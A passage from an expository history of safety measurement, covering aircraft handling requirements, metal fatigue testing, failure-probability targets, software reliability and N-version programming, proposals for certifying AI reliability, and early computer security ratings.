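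A customer, United Airlines, revived this research in 1935 by hiring Edward Warner, Norton's former co-author, to write the specifications for the DC-4, a four-engined airliner about three times the size of the DC-3. The controls of large aircraft were often heavy and slow to respond, which exhausted their pilots, and nobody knew how the DC-4 would handle. Warner asked airline pilots, engineers and researchers what made an aircraft pleasant or unpleasant to fly, and turned their answers into quantities designers could use. In January 1936 the NACA agreed to test his draft.

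Pilots' descriptions alone would not have been enough. That same month Melvin Gough, a NACA test pilot, published a study of how hard pilots can push and pull on the controls. He found that they misjudged the force by as much as 50%, underestimating small forces and overestimating large ones.

### A requirement that measured the wrong thing

*Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (Soule, 1940) describes the trial of Warner's draft. Hartley Soule's team at Langley fitted a five-seat Stinson cabin aircraft with recording instruments and flew it for about 20 hours. (Soule dates the flights to autumn 1937, but the letters Gorn found date them to the previous winter.) For each requirement, the team wrote down a procedure, followed it and compared the result with the proposed limit.

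One requirement concerned a slow oscillation in which the aircraft alternately descends and climbs, speeding up on the way down and slowing on the way up. A pilot can start it by pushing the nose down, gaining a little speed and letting go of the controls. Warner's draft required each cycle to last at least 40 seconds and the oscillation to shrink to a fifth of its size within four cycles. The Stinson's cycles were shorter than 40 seconds at every speed up to 140 miles per hour.

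The Stinson would have failed if the requirements had been final. Soule compared it with other aircraft and concluded that the 40-second limit was wrong. Designers had little control over the length of the cycle, which depended mainly on speed. Soule proposed replacing the limit with a formula, *P* = 0.262*V*, where *P* is the length of a cycle in seconds and *V* is the speed in miles per hour. At 100 miles per hour that gives 26 seconds, with some allowance on either side.

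Soule also suggested dropping the rule on how fast the oscillation should die away. Soule's earlier study of eight aircraft had found that this oscillation apparently made no difference to what pilots thought of the handling. It is so slow that a pilot corrects it without noticing. Engineers could measure it well, but it had no construct validity as a measure of handling. Soule described most of the draft's other numerical limits as "quantitatively unreliable", because nobody yet had the data to say what satisfactory handling was.

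The lack of agreed limits soon caused a dispute. In autumn 1937 United lent the NACA a DC-3 for six days of tests. The researchers judged its stability in pitch poor and warned that the pilot could lose control of its roll at low speed. Senior executives of three airlines wrote to the government that the DC-3's flying characteristics were "entirely satisfactory", and there was no standard for deciding who was right.

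The NACA's secrecy was also an obstacle. When Warner asked it to send researchers and instruments to the DC-4's test flights, its director, George Lewis, was reluctant, partly because the laboratory's methods would then become common knowledge. The airlines that had ordered the DC-4 most needed those methods, because they carried about 90% of American air passengers.

### Gilruth's numbers

Robert Gilruth, a young engineer who later directed NASA's centre for human spaceflight, took over the project in 1938. The method was laborious. Technicians fitted an aircraft with instruments that recorded its speed, acceleration and rate of rotation, as well as the position of each control and the force on it. A test pilot flew a fixed list of manoeuvres and gave an opinion of the handling. Engineers then plotted the records by hand and looked for measurements that correlated with the pilots' opinions.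 Testing a B-17 bomber took ten flights totalling 20 hours.

By 1941 the laboratory had fully tested 16 aircraft. They ranged from light aircraft to a bomber with a 150-foot wingspan, according to *Journey in Aeronautical Research* (Phillips, 1998), the memoir of an engineer who joined Gilruth's group. The variety mattered because a quantity that correlates with good handling in one aircraft may be unrelated to it in another.

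Gilruth published the results in 1943 in *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*. The best-known requirement limits how hard a pilot has to pull to make the aircraft turn or climb sharply. Such manoeuvres make everything on board feel heavier, an effect pilots measure in *g*. Level flight is 1 *g*, and at 2 *g* everything feels twice its normal weight. For transports and heavy bombers, Gilruth wrote that "the gradient should be less than 50 pounds per g", meaning that each extra *g* should take less than 50 pounds of pull. For lighter types, the limit was 6 pounds, because fighter pilots had described anything above that as heavy.

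Controls can also be too light. If a small tug produces a violent manoeuvre, a pilot can break the wings by accident. Gilruth therefore required a steady pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load the structure was allowed to carry. A fighter allowed to reach 9 *g* can gain 8 *g* over level flight, so the pull had to be at least 30 ÷ 8, or about 4 pounds per *g*. The designer of such a fighter had to aim for 4 to 6 pounds per *g*. Anyone with a force gauge and an accelerometer could then check whether the controls were responsive without being twitchy.

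Gilruth left out the slow oscillation but included a fast one that lasts only a few seconds. After the pilot moves the elevator (the hinged part of the tail that raises or lowers the nose) and quickly releases it, the motion "should have completely disappeared after one cycle". Gusts can set off this oscillation and make the ride rough, and at high speed it causes severe accelerations.

Some limits depended on what designers could achieve as well as what pilots wanted. For example, Gilruth did not require stability at full power with the wing flaps down, because changing the power or flap setting then upset the balance of existing aircraft so much that stability would have made little difference. He expected to tighten the requirements as designs improved.

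### How good was the evidence?

Phillips soon checked the requirements by testing two British wartime fighters, reporting on the Hurricane in April 1942 and on the Spitfire shortly afterwards. He writes that the data confirmed most of Gilruth's requirements. This is decent evidence, since Gilruth had not used either aircraft to set the limits.

This evidence is weaker than that from the streptomycin trial, which counted deaths. The NACA compared its measurements with the opinions of a few expert pilots, mostly its own, and nobody showed that aircraft meeting the requirements crashed less often. But pilots' opinions were hard to replace. Harper and Cooper explain that a good pilot compensates for a bad aircraft, and so may fly it as accurately as a good one while working much harder. An engineer who measured only accuracy would miss the difference, at least until the pilot was tired or faced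 an emergency.

The US Navy issued a specification for flying qualities in 1942, and the Army Air Forces issued one in 1943. Both services used them to decide whether to accept new aircraft. The services were customers rather than regulators, but a maker could lose the sale if its aircraft did not meet the specification, so this use was close enough to regulation to count as binding.

The old requirements had not been written for aircraft whose electronics delayed the pilot's commands. Harper and Cooper describe new fighters, and the Space Shuttle, in which electronic systems carried those commands to the control surfaces. Some of these aircraft oscillated dangerously in ways that analysis and ground simulators had not predicted, and a common cause was a short delay in the electronics. A delay of 0.15 seconds is hardly noticeable in a hard turn, but when the pilot tries to hold the nose on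 one point, each correction arrives late and makes the error worse.

### Metal fatigue and the Comet

A metal part that easily carries a heavy load once may break after carrying a much lighter load ten thousand times. This is metal fatigue: each repetition lengthens a tiny crack until the remaining metal breaks. Railway engineers encountered it in the nineteenth century, when axles broke after years of normal use. The German engineer August Wöhler measured it by loading test pieces repeatedly and counting the repetitions until they failed. An aircraft is harder to test than an axle because it has thousands of joints, holes and corners where a crack can start.

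The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew so high that its cabin had to be pressurised, and the pressure stretched the fuselage slightly on every flight. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21.

British government engineers at Farnborough put a complete Comet fuselage in a water tank and simulated repeated flights by pumping water in and out of the cabin while jacks bent the wings. Because water hardly compresses, the cabin tore without exploding, and the engineers could see where the crack had started. The cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including those the aircraft had made in service. The Comets that crashed had made about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

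De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it survived about 18,000 pressurisations, far more than an airliner would need. But the same section had earlier been used for a strength test, at about twice the normal pressure. That overload permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points, such as the corners of the windows. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those points, which slowed the growth of cracks. The strength test had therefore made the section last longer than the cabins in service, which had never taken such an overload. De Havilland could have repeated both tests and got the same result, but it would still have been a poor guide to how long those cabins would last.

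### Three ways to regulate cracks

Engineers already had one approach, called **safe-life**. The maker repeatedly loads a part to simulate flights until it fails, divides the number of flights it lasted by a safety factor, and tells airlines to replace parts of that design after the resulting number of flights. If the test part lasts 60,000 simulated flights and the factor is three, airlines have to scrap each part after 20,000 flights, even if it looks perfect. Makers need the factor because apparently identical parts can have very different lives, as the Comets did.

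In 1956 US rules gave makers of airliners a second option, called **fail-safe**. The maker assumes that one important part has already broken, and shows that the rest of the structure can still carry nearly the heaviest load expected in service. The maker then doesn't have to predict when the part will break. This approach relies on someone finding the broken part before another one breaks, but the 1956 rule did not require the maker to work out how often to inspect the structure.

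The weakness became obvious in 1977, when a Boeing 707 cargo aircraft lost part of its tail while approaching Lusaka, Zambia. All six people on board died. The tail was supposed to be fail-safe, but a fatigue crack had grown undetected through one of its main members, and the remaining structure was not strong enough to carry the load.

Since 1978, US rules have required **damage tolerance** for new designs, except where it is impractical, as it often is for landing gear. The maker assumes that a crack exists and uses tests and calculations to estimate how fast it would grow. Inspectors have to find the crack between the time it becomes reliably detectable and the time the structure can no longer carry the required load. If that period lasts 12,000 flights, the maker might call for an inspection every 4,000, which gives inspectors about three chances to find the crack.

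| Approach | What the maker has to show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-life | The part will last a stated number of flights, with a margin | The test part may last longer than the parts in service |
| Fail-safe | The structure can carry a large load with one part broken | Nobody may notice the broken part |
| Damage tolerance | Inspectors will have time to find a crack before it becomes dangerous | Inspectors may miss it, or several cracks may join up |

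In 1988, after an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 had made nearly 90,000 flights, many small cracks along a row of its rivets linked together. A large part of the cabin roof tore off, and a flight attendant died. Ten years later the FAA, the US aviation regulator, began requiring full-scale fatigue tests to show that this kind of cracking will not occur within an aircraft's intended life.

Each change followed an accident that the existing method should have prevented, so it is difficult to say when fatigue testing became valid. The best single date is 1954, when the water tank test reproduced the kind of failure that had destroyed aircraft in service. One tank test and two crashes provide little statistical evidence, but engineers could also compare the metal torn in the test with the wreckage.

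### One in a billion

Safety also depends on equipment such as hydraulics, electrical power and instruments. Regulators limit the probability of an equipment failure that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per hour of flight, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this limit to rough estimates made for Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner.

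In the 1960s the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. For Concorde they wanted the rate of such accidents to be no higher than this:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or one in ten million

This limit covered all catastrophic system failures together. During certification, the authorities realised that adding up the probability of every hazard would be an "onerous and somewhat impractical task". They assumed instead that there were no more than a hundred failure conditions that could destroy the aircraft, and gave each an equal share:

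10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion

Of the three numbers used to set the limit, only the accident rate was close to being a measurement. The tenth was an estimate, and the hundred was a convenient assumption. If the authorities had chosen a fifth and five hundred, the limit would have been 0.4 in a billion. A limit chosen this way can still be useful, as speed limits are, but meeting it doesn't prove that an aircraft will have any particular accident rate. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals.

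The British copied the Concorde requirements into their general rules for aircraft. The FAA adopted the approach in an advisory circular, a document that explains how a maker can show that it meets a regulation, on 7 September 1982. The probabilities have not changed since. The current circular matches them to the severity of a failure:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
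|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers calculate the probability from failures common enough to count. Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of two pumps, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit.

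If a burst tyre can cut the pipes to both pumps, and this happens once in ten million hours, the probability of losing both is about 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is a hundred times the limit, even though each pump is as reliable as before. Most of the work therefore goes into finding causes that the pumps share, such as a fire, a leak or a maintenance mistake. An engineer who misses one will underestimate the risk and could judge a dangerous aircraft to be safe.

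Hidden failures cause a similar problem. If the second pump is only a backup and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, it may have been broken for weeks when the first one fails. With the same failure rate, the backup is out of order about 0.5% of the time. The combined probability becomes 10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, or fifty times the limit. Checking more often would lower this probability without any change to the pumps.

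### Why the number is not enough

The FAA does not let makers rely on the calculation alone. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Under the regulation, with very narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the maker thinks it is. The Concorde standard had a similar rule, so it originally gave no figure for an individual catastrophic failure. Makers must also justify their data and assumptions, and engineers and officials still have to use judgement.

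The FAA leaves some risks out of its probability requirements because nobody can calculate them well. It does not consider it feasible to put a probability on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. Makers have to show that the crew can reasonably be expected to notice a failure and respond in time, an assumption that proved wrong for the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA also does not ask for the probability of failures in some emergency-exit equipment, because evacuations vary too much. For complicated systems, including software, it accepts process assurance, which means checking how carefully the maker developed the system instead of measuring how often it fails.

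According to the FAA, experience in service has shown that this whole approach achieves acceptable safety. Airliners have flown under these rules for decades, so this is real evidence, but it applies to the combination of backup systems, inspections, judgement and numbers. We can't tell from their safety record whether airliners would be just as safe with a limit of one in 500 million. Checking directly would require enough flying, on unchanged designs, to count failures that are supposed to happen once in a billion hours.

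So the figure became part of certification without anyone having validated it. The case for this is fairly strong, because calculating the figure makes engineers list what can go wrong and look for shared causes, which is useful even if the result is off by a factor of ten. But a company or an official may treat a small enough number as proof of safety and stop looking for problems.

### The dates for aircraft

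All three properties share the same law and the same possible starting points. For handling, a repeatable method dates from 1941, when the NACA had put 16 aircraft through its standard tests. Validation dates from 1942, with the wartime fighters, if expert opinion is accepted as the outcome. For fatigue, both the repeatable method and its validation date from the Farnborough test. For failure probability, the written method dates from the Concorde standard, but the FAA's own warnings about uncertainty leave some doubt that two teams would calculate the same number.

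| Property | Wide deployment | First binding safety law | Repeatable method | Validated method | Binding use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling | 1914 or 1936 | 1926 | 1941 | 1942 | 1942 |
| Metal fatigue | 1914 or 1936 | 1926 | 1954 | 1954 | 1956 |
| Failure probability | 1914 or 1936 | 1926 | 1960s | Not yet | 1982 |

The maturation lag for handling is 28 years from the first scheduled flights, or 6 years from 1936. The shorter figure understates how long the work took, because the NACA had started its tests in 1919, long before most people flew. The adoption lag is zero in either case. The military services wrote the requirements into their specifications almost as soon as Gilruth had them, because they were buying thousands of aircraft and needed such requirements.

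For fatigue, the lag to the 1956 rule is 42 years from 1914 or 20 years from 1936, and adoption took only the last two. If the method was not good enough until damage tolerance arrived in 1978, the lag is 22 years longer. On the other hand, high-flying jets with pressurised cabins were almost a new product, and the rule came only four years after the Comet first carried passengers.

The maturation lag for failure probability is censored, because the measurement had not matured by 2026. The lag by then was more than 112 years counting from the first scheduled flights, or more than 90 counting from 1936. The FAA had been using failure probabilities for the last 44 of those years.

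## Software reliability: models that could not reach the levels regulators needed

Software was in wide use by the mid-1960s. The US Air Force had used computers to track aircraft since 1958, American Airlines had moved its seat reservations onto one by 1964, and banks and government offices were buying thousands more. Large programs often arrived late and full of mistakes. In October 1968 NATO brought about fifty specialists to Garmisch, West Germany, to discuss the problem. Some spoke of a "software crisis", but they had no accepted way to measure how reliable a program was.

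The methods used to measure the reliability of pumps were little help with software. Pumps wear out, so engineers can run many identical ones and count the failures. Software fails when an input triggers a mistake in the program, not because it wears out, and every copy contains the same mistake. But nobody can predict when such an input will arrive, so it still makes sense to talk about a failure rate, the average number of failures per hour of running.

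### Predicting reliability from past failures

A reliability growth model estimates how reliable a program has become from the failures that its programmers have already seen and fixed. Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published one of the first in 1972. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, set out its assumptions. The program starts with an unknown number of faults, *N*, and each adds the same amount, *φ*, to the failure rate. Whenever the program fails, programmers immediately fix the fault responsible, and the fix always works. While they wait for failure number *i*, the failure rate is therefore

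*λᵢ* = *φ* × (*N* − *i* + 1)

and the average wait is 1/*λᵢ*. Suppose a program starts with five faults, each adding 0.02 failures per hour.

| Failure | Faults left before it | Failure rate per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 0.10 | 10 hours |
| 2nd | 4 | 0.08 | 12.5 hours |
| 3rd | 3 | 0.06 | 16.7 hours |
| 4th | 2 | 0.04 | 25 hours |
| 5th | 1 | 0.02 | 50 hours |

A tester knows only the waits and has to estimate *N* and *φ* from them. If the first three waits equal their averages, the best fit is *N* = 5 and *φ* = 0.02, which is correct. But real waits vary a lot, and about one time in six the third wait would be at least 30 hours instead of the average 16.7. If it is 30 hours, the best fit is *N* = 3, and the tester concludes that the program is now perfect.

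The same thing happened with real programs. In one dataset that Littlewood and Sofer examined, every estimate from the 25th failure onwards implied that no faults were left, and each time the program failed again. The model was too optimistic on almost every dataset they tried. They got better predictions by considering a range of possible values for the failure rate instead of only the best-fitting one.

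The assumption that all faults are equal was also wrong. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent errors first, so each later fix tends to improve the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

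Even so, growth models became useful for modest targets. By 1993, according to Littlewood and Strigini, testers could apply several models to the same program, check which had best predicted its recent failures, and often get accurate predictions. The tests had to resemble real use, because a program that rarely fails for one customer may fail often for another. Further testing also brought diminishing returns. In one military control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing and 1,054 units after 74,364, so nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable.

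### How long a test would have to run

Airliners needed far higher reliability than that. The usual target for a catastrophic failure was one in a billion hours, which regulators had adopted from Concorde. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could show by testing that a program met such a target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, separately made the same argument that year.

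Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). The tester wants a program that is only just too unreliable to have a small chance, *α*, of getting through the test. Setting e^(−*λt*) equal to *α* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = −ln(*α*) ÷ *λ*

For 99% confidence, *α* is 0.01 and −ln(*α*) is about 4.6, so with a target of one failure in a billion hours, the program has to run for about 4.6 billion hours without failing.

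| Target | Failure-free test on one computer | On 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 hours | 192 days | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 53 years | 19 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 5,250 years | 5 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 525,000 years | 525 years |

If the program fails and the programmers change it, the clock starts again, because they now have a different program.

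Reliability growth models do not remove the need for very long tests. Butler and Finelli took an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. They assumed that this trend would continue until the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight was one in a billion. On that assumption, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

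Faster computers have made much longer tests possible. If a thousand machines each simulated flight a thousand times faster than real time, they could get through 4.6 billion hours in about six months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. But the result depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether it correctly judges the program's answers. Suppose the simulator leaves out a combination of bad weather and a broken sensor that occurs once in ten million hours and always makes the program fail. The program could pass the test and still fail a hundred times more often than the target allows.

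The limit is also less severe for some systems, such as software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, which has to work only when something goes wrong. British guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow an assumed failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for such software. By the same reasoning as above, about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support that figure with 99% confidence, and a test of that size is manageable. A plant that needs more safety can add a separate shutdown system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that standards may miss chances to reduce risk because they leave out measurements that are possible only for some software.

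### Why three programs are not much safer than one

Engineers proposed backup programs, modeled on the backup pumps in aircraft. Several teams would each write a program to the same specification, and the system would use the answer that most of the programs gave. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Each program would then need only modest reliability, which testers can measure.

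In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. An extra version, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

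Individually, the programs were good. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

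Programs can fail together even if no two contain the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard inputs and no others. Each program then fails once in 2,000 inputs, and two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or once in 4,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 4 million inputs.

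The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience, but a program by the most experienced real-time programmer among them also shared several faults with other programs. Supporters of the technique attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. Other experiments also found that failures were not independent. Extra versions did improve reliability, but much less than the multiplication suggests.

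A repeat of the experiment with AI got a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write 69 versions from the 1986 specification, in three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the entry test. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the Pascal versions had 426 shared failures, compared with the 6 expected if they had failed independently. The AI programs seem to have failed less often than the students' programs, but when one failed, others were very likely to fail with it.

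Butler and Finelli explain why measuring how often a particular system's versions fail together doesn't help. If the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, any two of three voting versions must fail together less often than that, and confirming this takes the same impossibly long test. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, a tester could run them all for a hundred years, see no shared failure and conclude that they were independent. They could still be failing together once in ten million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence implies.

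### Checking the work instead of the result

Regulators began certifying software before this problem was solved. *Design for Validation* reports that when Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on software to fly, its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify that software. Aviation relied instead on process assurance under DO-178, which the standards body RTCA first published in 1982 and revised in 1985, 1992 and 2011. RTCA considered setting numerical limits for software errors but decided against it because, as it explained in a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, no existing method gave figures trustworthy enough for certification.

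DO-178 assigns software a level based on how bad a failure would be, from A for software that could cause a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes what level A involves. Developers break down what the aircraft needs into increasingly detailed software requirements and then into code. They must be able to trace every requirement forward to the code and to a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts as a defect, even if it works. Someone other than the author must review the evidence.

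The tests also have to exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose reverse thrust should work only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level A, testers have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. They need at least three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

None of this produces a failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems first published in 1998, comes closer to claiming one. The strictest of its four safety levels allows a continuously operating system between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. For each level, the standard recommends practices for writing and checking the software. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found "little hard evidence" that such practices worked, and no agreement among the standard's users on what reliability the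 practices delivered. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at the top level but also includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

A development method's good track record adds only a little confidence in its next product. If the method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After 20 successes, there is still a 1 in 22 chance that the next product falls short. When the required reliability is very high, developers also rarely know whether the earlier products achieved it.

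### The accident record and the 737 MAX

The best evidence for process assurance is that airliners rarely crash. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial crash on record resulted from a failure of software certified under DO-178. Butler and Finelli had warned in 1993 that without a major change in methods, major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency", but commercial flying became much safer.

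As with other aircraft systems, though, a good safety record cannot confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours in total. If one of their software systems fails at ten times the target rate, it will cause 0.9 crashes on average over that time, and there is a 41% chance that it causes none. Combining the hours of many types of aircraft gives a larger sample, but it measures only their average failure rate, and a new design could be much worse.

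Levy and Perl's claim also rests on a 2011 paper, which predates the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Larger engines had changed that aircraft's handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. In October 2018, after a false reading, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air flight until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

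The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react correctly within seconds, so it did not class an unwanted activation as catastrophic. If it had, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

DO-178 is used to check code against requirements. The mistake came earlier, in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, which has its own guidelines, so defenders of DO-178 can fairly say that a different procedure failed. But this makes the clean record less impressive, because the record then leaves out every crash in which software correctly carried out a bad instruction, and passengers face that risk too.

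Experts also drew opposite lessons from the impossibility of testing. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, some cited it to justify DO-178's refusal to use numbers. Others also rejected numbers but wanted stronger practices than the existing ones. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between two sets of practices means asking which makes accidents less likely, which is a question about probability. This seems right. The accident record makes it likely that process assurance does a lot of good, but without such comparisons nobody can tell which of its expensive steps help.

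### Applying the same methods to AI

Levy and Perl want to bring numerical targets to AI. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and a range of conditions, such as glare on a camera. The developer would then make many small random changes to sample inputs and record the AI system's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. Fitting a statistical curve to those figures gives an estimate of how often the system would choose a wrong answer.

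In earlier tests on small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where the true probability can be calculated exactly, this technique's estimates were within 1% of it. In tests on language models with random typing errors in the input, the figures often did not follow the curve that the method assumes, so its formal guarantee did not apply, but the estimates were still close.

Levy and Perl only propose the certificate. Their main example is an automatic braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measurements from one. They note that a formula called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed, but they don't calculate it. If the target is one failure in a billion images, 99% confidence requires 4.6 ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²), or about 2.3 billion billion images. At a million images a second, that would take 73,000 years. An error of up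 to 1% is also ten million times larger than the failure rate they hope to certify. The method might be useful for modest targets, as growth models were.

DO-178's method of tracing requirements does not work for AI because no requirement corresponds to a particular number inside a neural network. Zietsman proposes applying the method to the written instructions that developers give AI systems. When he had AI models score 34 such documents, 32 fell below his threshold, and none stated when it would need review. But Zietsman designed the scoring himself, which he acknowledges makes the result partly circular, and he has no data on whether systems with better documents fail less often.

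Other researchers have run into the old limits. *CUBICS* (2026) treats it as impractical to prove by mileage that self-driving cars very rarely have accidents, and estimates a separate failure rate for each driving situation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers traditionally list every hazard before a system goes into operation, which is infeasible for AI because some of its abilities are discovered only in realistic testing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the full set of reliability methods, including growth models, and still concludes that AI urgently needs new measurements.

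### The dates for software

Software was in wide use by about 1965, but airliners came to depend on it much later, which can reasonably be dated to 1988, when the A320 entered service. No early law covered the safety of software in general. In aviation, existing safety law applied to everything on board, so the table uses 1982, when the FAA first recognised DO-178 as a way to comply. A repeatable method for measuring modest levels of reliability dates from Jelinski and Moranda's model. Validation dates from 1986, when researchers published predictions from testing that had proved accurate in real use.

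| Property | Wide deployment | First binding safety law | Repeatable method | Validated method | Binding use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest reliability | 1965 | None for software in general | 1972 | 1986 | No general requirement |
| Very high reliability (censored) | 1965 or 1988 | 1982, aviation only | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

For modest reliability, the discovery lag is 21 years. Regulators have never made the measurement a general requirement, so its maturation lag is censored at more than 61 years. For very high reliability, even the discovery lag is censored, at more than 61 years counted from 1965 or more than 38 counted from 1988. Aviation has used process assurance for 44 years, but this doesn't count as binding use here because process assurance doesn't measure how often software fails.

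## Security scoring: a number adopted before it was validated

In the early 1960s, engineers at MIT built one of the first time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Users had to rely on the system to keep their files separate. One afternoon in the mid-1960s, two temporary files got swapped, and everyone who logged in saw a list of all the users' passwords.

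A failure rate is a poor measure of security risk. Suppose a program fails on one rare input that ordinary users supply once in ten million hours. An attacker who knows about that input can supply it every second. During the 1970s the US military therefore tested some of its computers by asking experts to break in, and they usually succeeded. Their success showed that those computers were insecure, but a failed attempt would have shown very little, since a better team might have succeeded.

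### Certificates for secure computers

In 1983 a security centre run by the US National Security Agency published criteria for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The criteria defined seven classes, from D (the lowest) to A1. A C2 system had to identify each user, let users control who could read their files, and keep a log. The B classes also had to enforce labels such as "secret", even if a file's owner wanted to share it. The designers of an A1 system had to give a mathematical argument that the design obeyed its security rules.

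A rating meant that government evaluators had found the required features and checked how carefully the maker had designed, documented and tested them. This was largely process assurance, as in aviation software. Nobody measured how often attackers broke into C2-rated systems compared with unrated ones.

The evaluators charged no fee, but makers had to produce a lot of documentation, and an evaluation could take years. By the time it finished, the maker was often selling a newer version, which the rating didn't cover. A 1987 policy required federal agencies to reach C2 by 1992, but many went on buying unrated products, which were newer and cheaper. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a system meant for A1 and cancelled it in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. Microsoft's Windows NT earned a C2 rating in 1995, but only for a computer with no network connection.

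The United States, Canada and several European countries then merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, first published in 1996. Makers now paid commercial laboratories to evaluate their products, and wrote the document listing the threats each product was supposed to resist. Windows 2000 received the fourth of seven assurance levels in 2002, on the assumption that its users were not hostile. Microsoft kept having to issue urgent security patches for it.

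In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that an evaluation at that level could take up to two years and cost several hundred thousand dollars, and that the programme lacked measures of its own effectiveness. The scheme continued because US policy required evaluated products in national security systems, but ordinary buyers had little reason to pay for a certificate that did not measure the likelihood of a break-in.

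### Eight answers and a formula

Companies also needed to know which of the thousands of known flaws in their existing computers to fix first. Each software vendor rated flaws on its own scale, much as Halley's workmen had each marked thermometers with their own. A council that advised the US president commissioned a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and published it in 2005. FIRST, an international association of security teams, has maintained it since.

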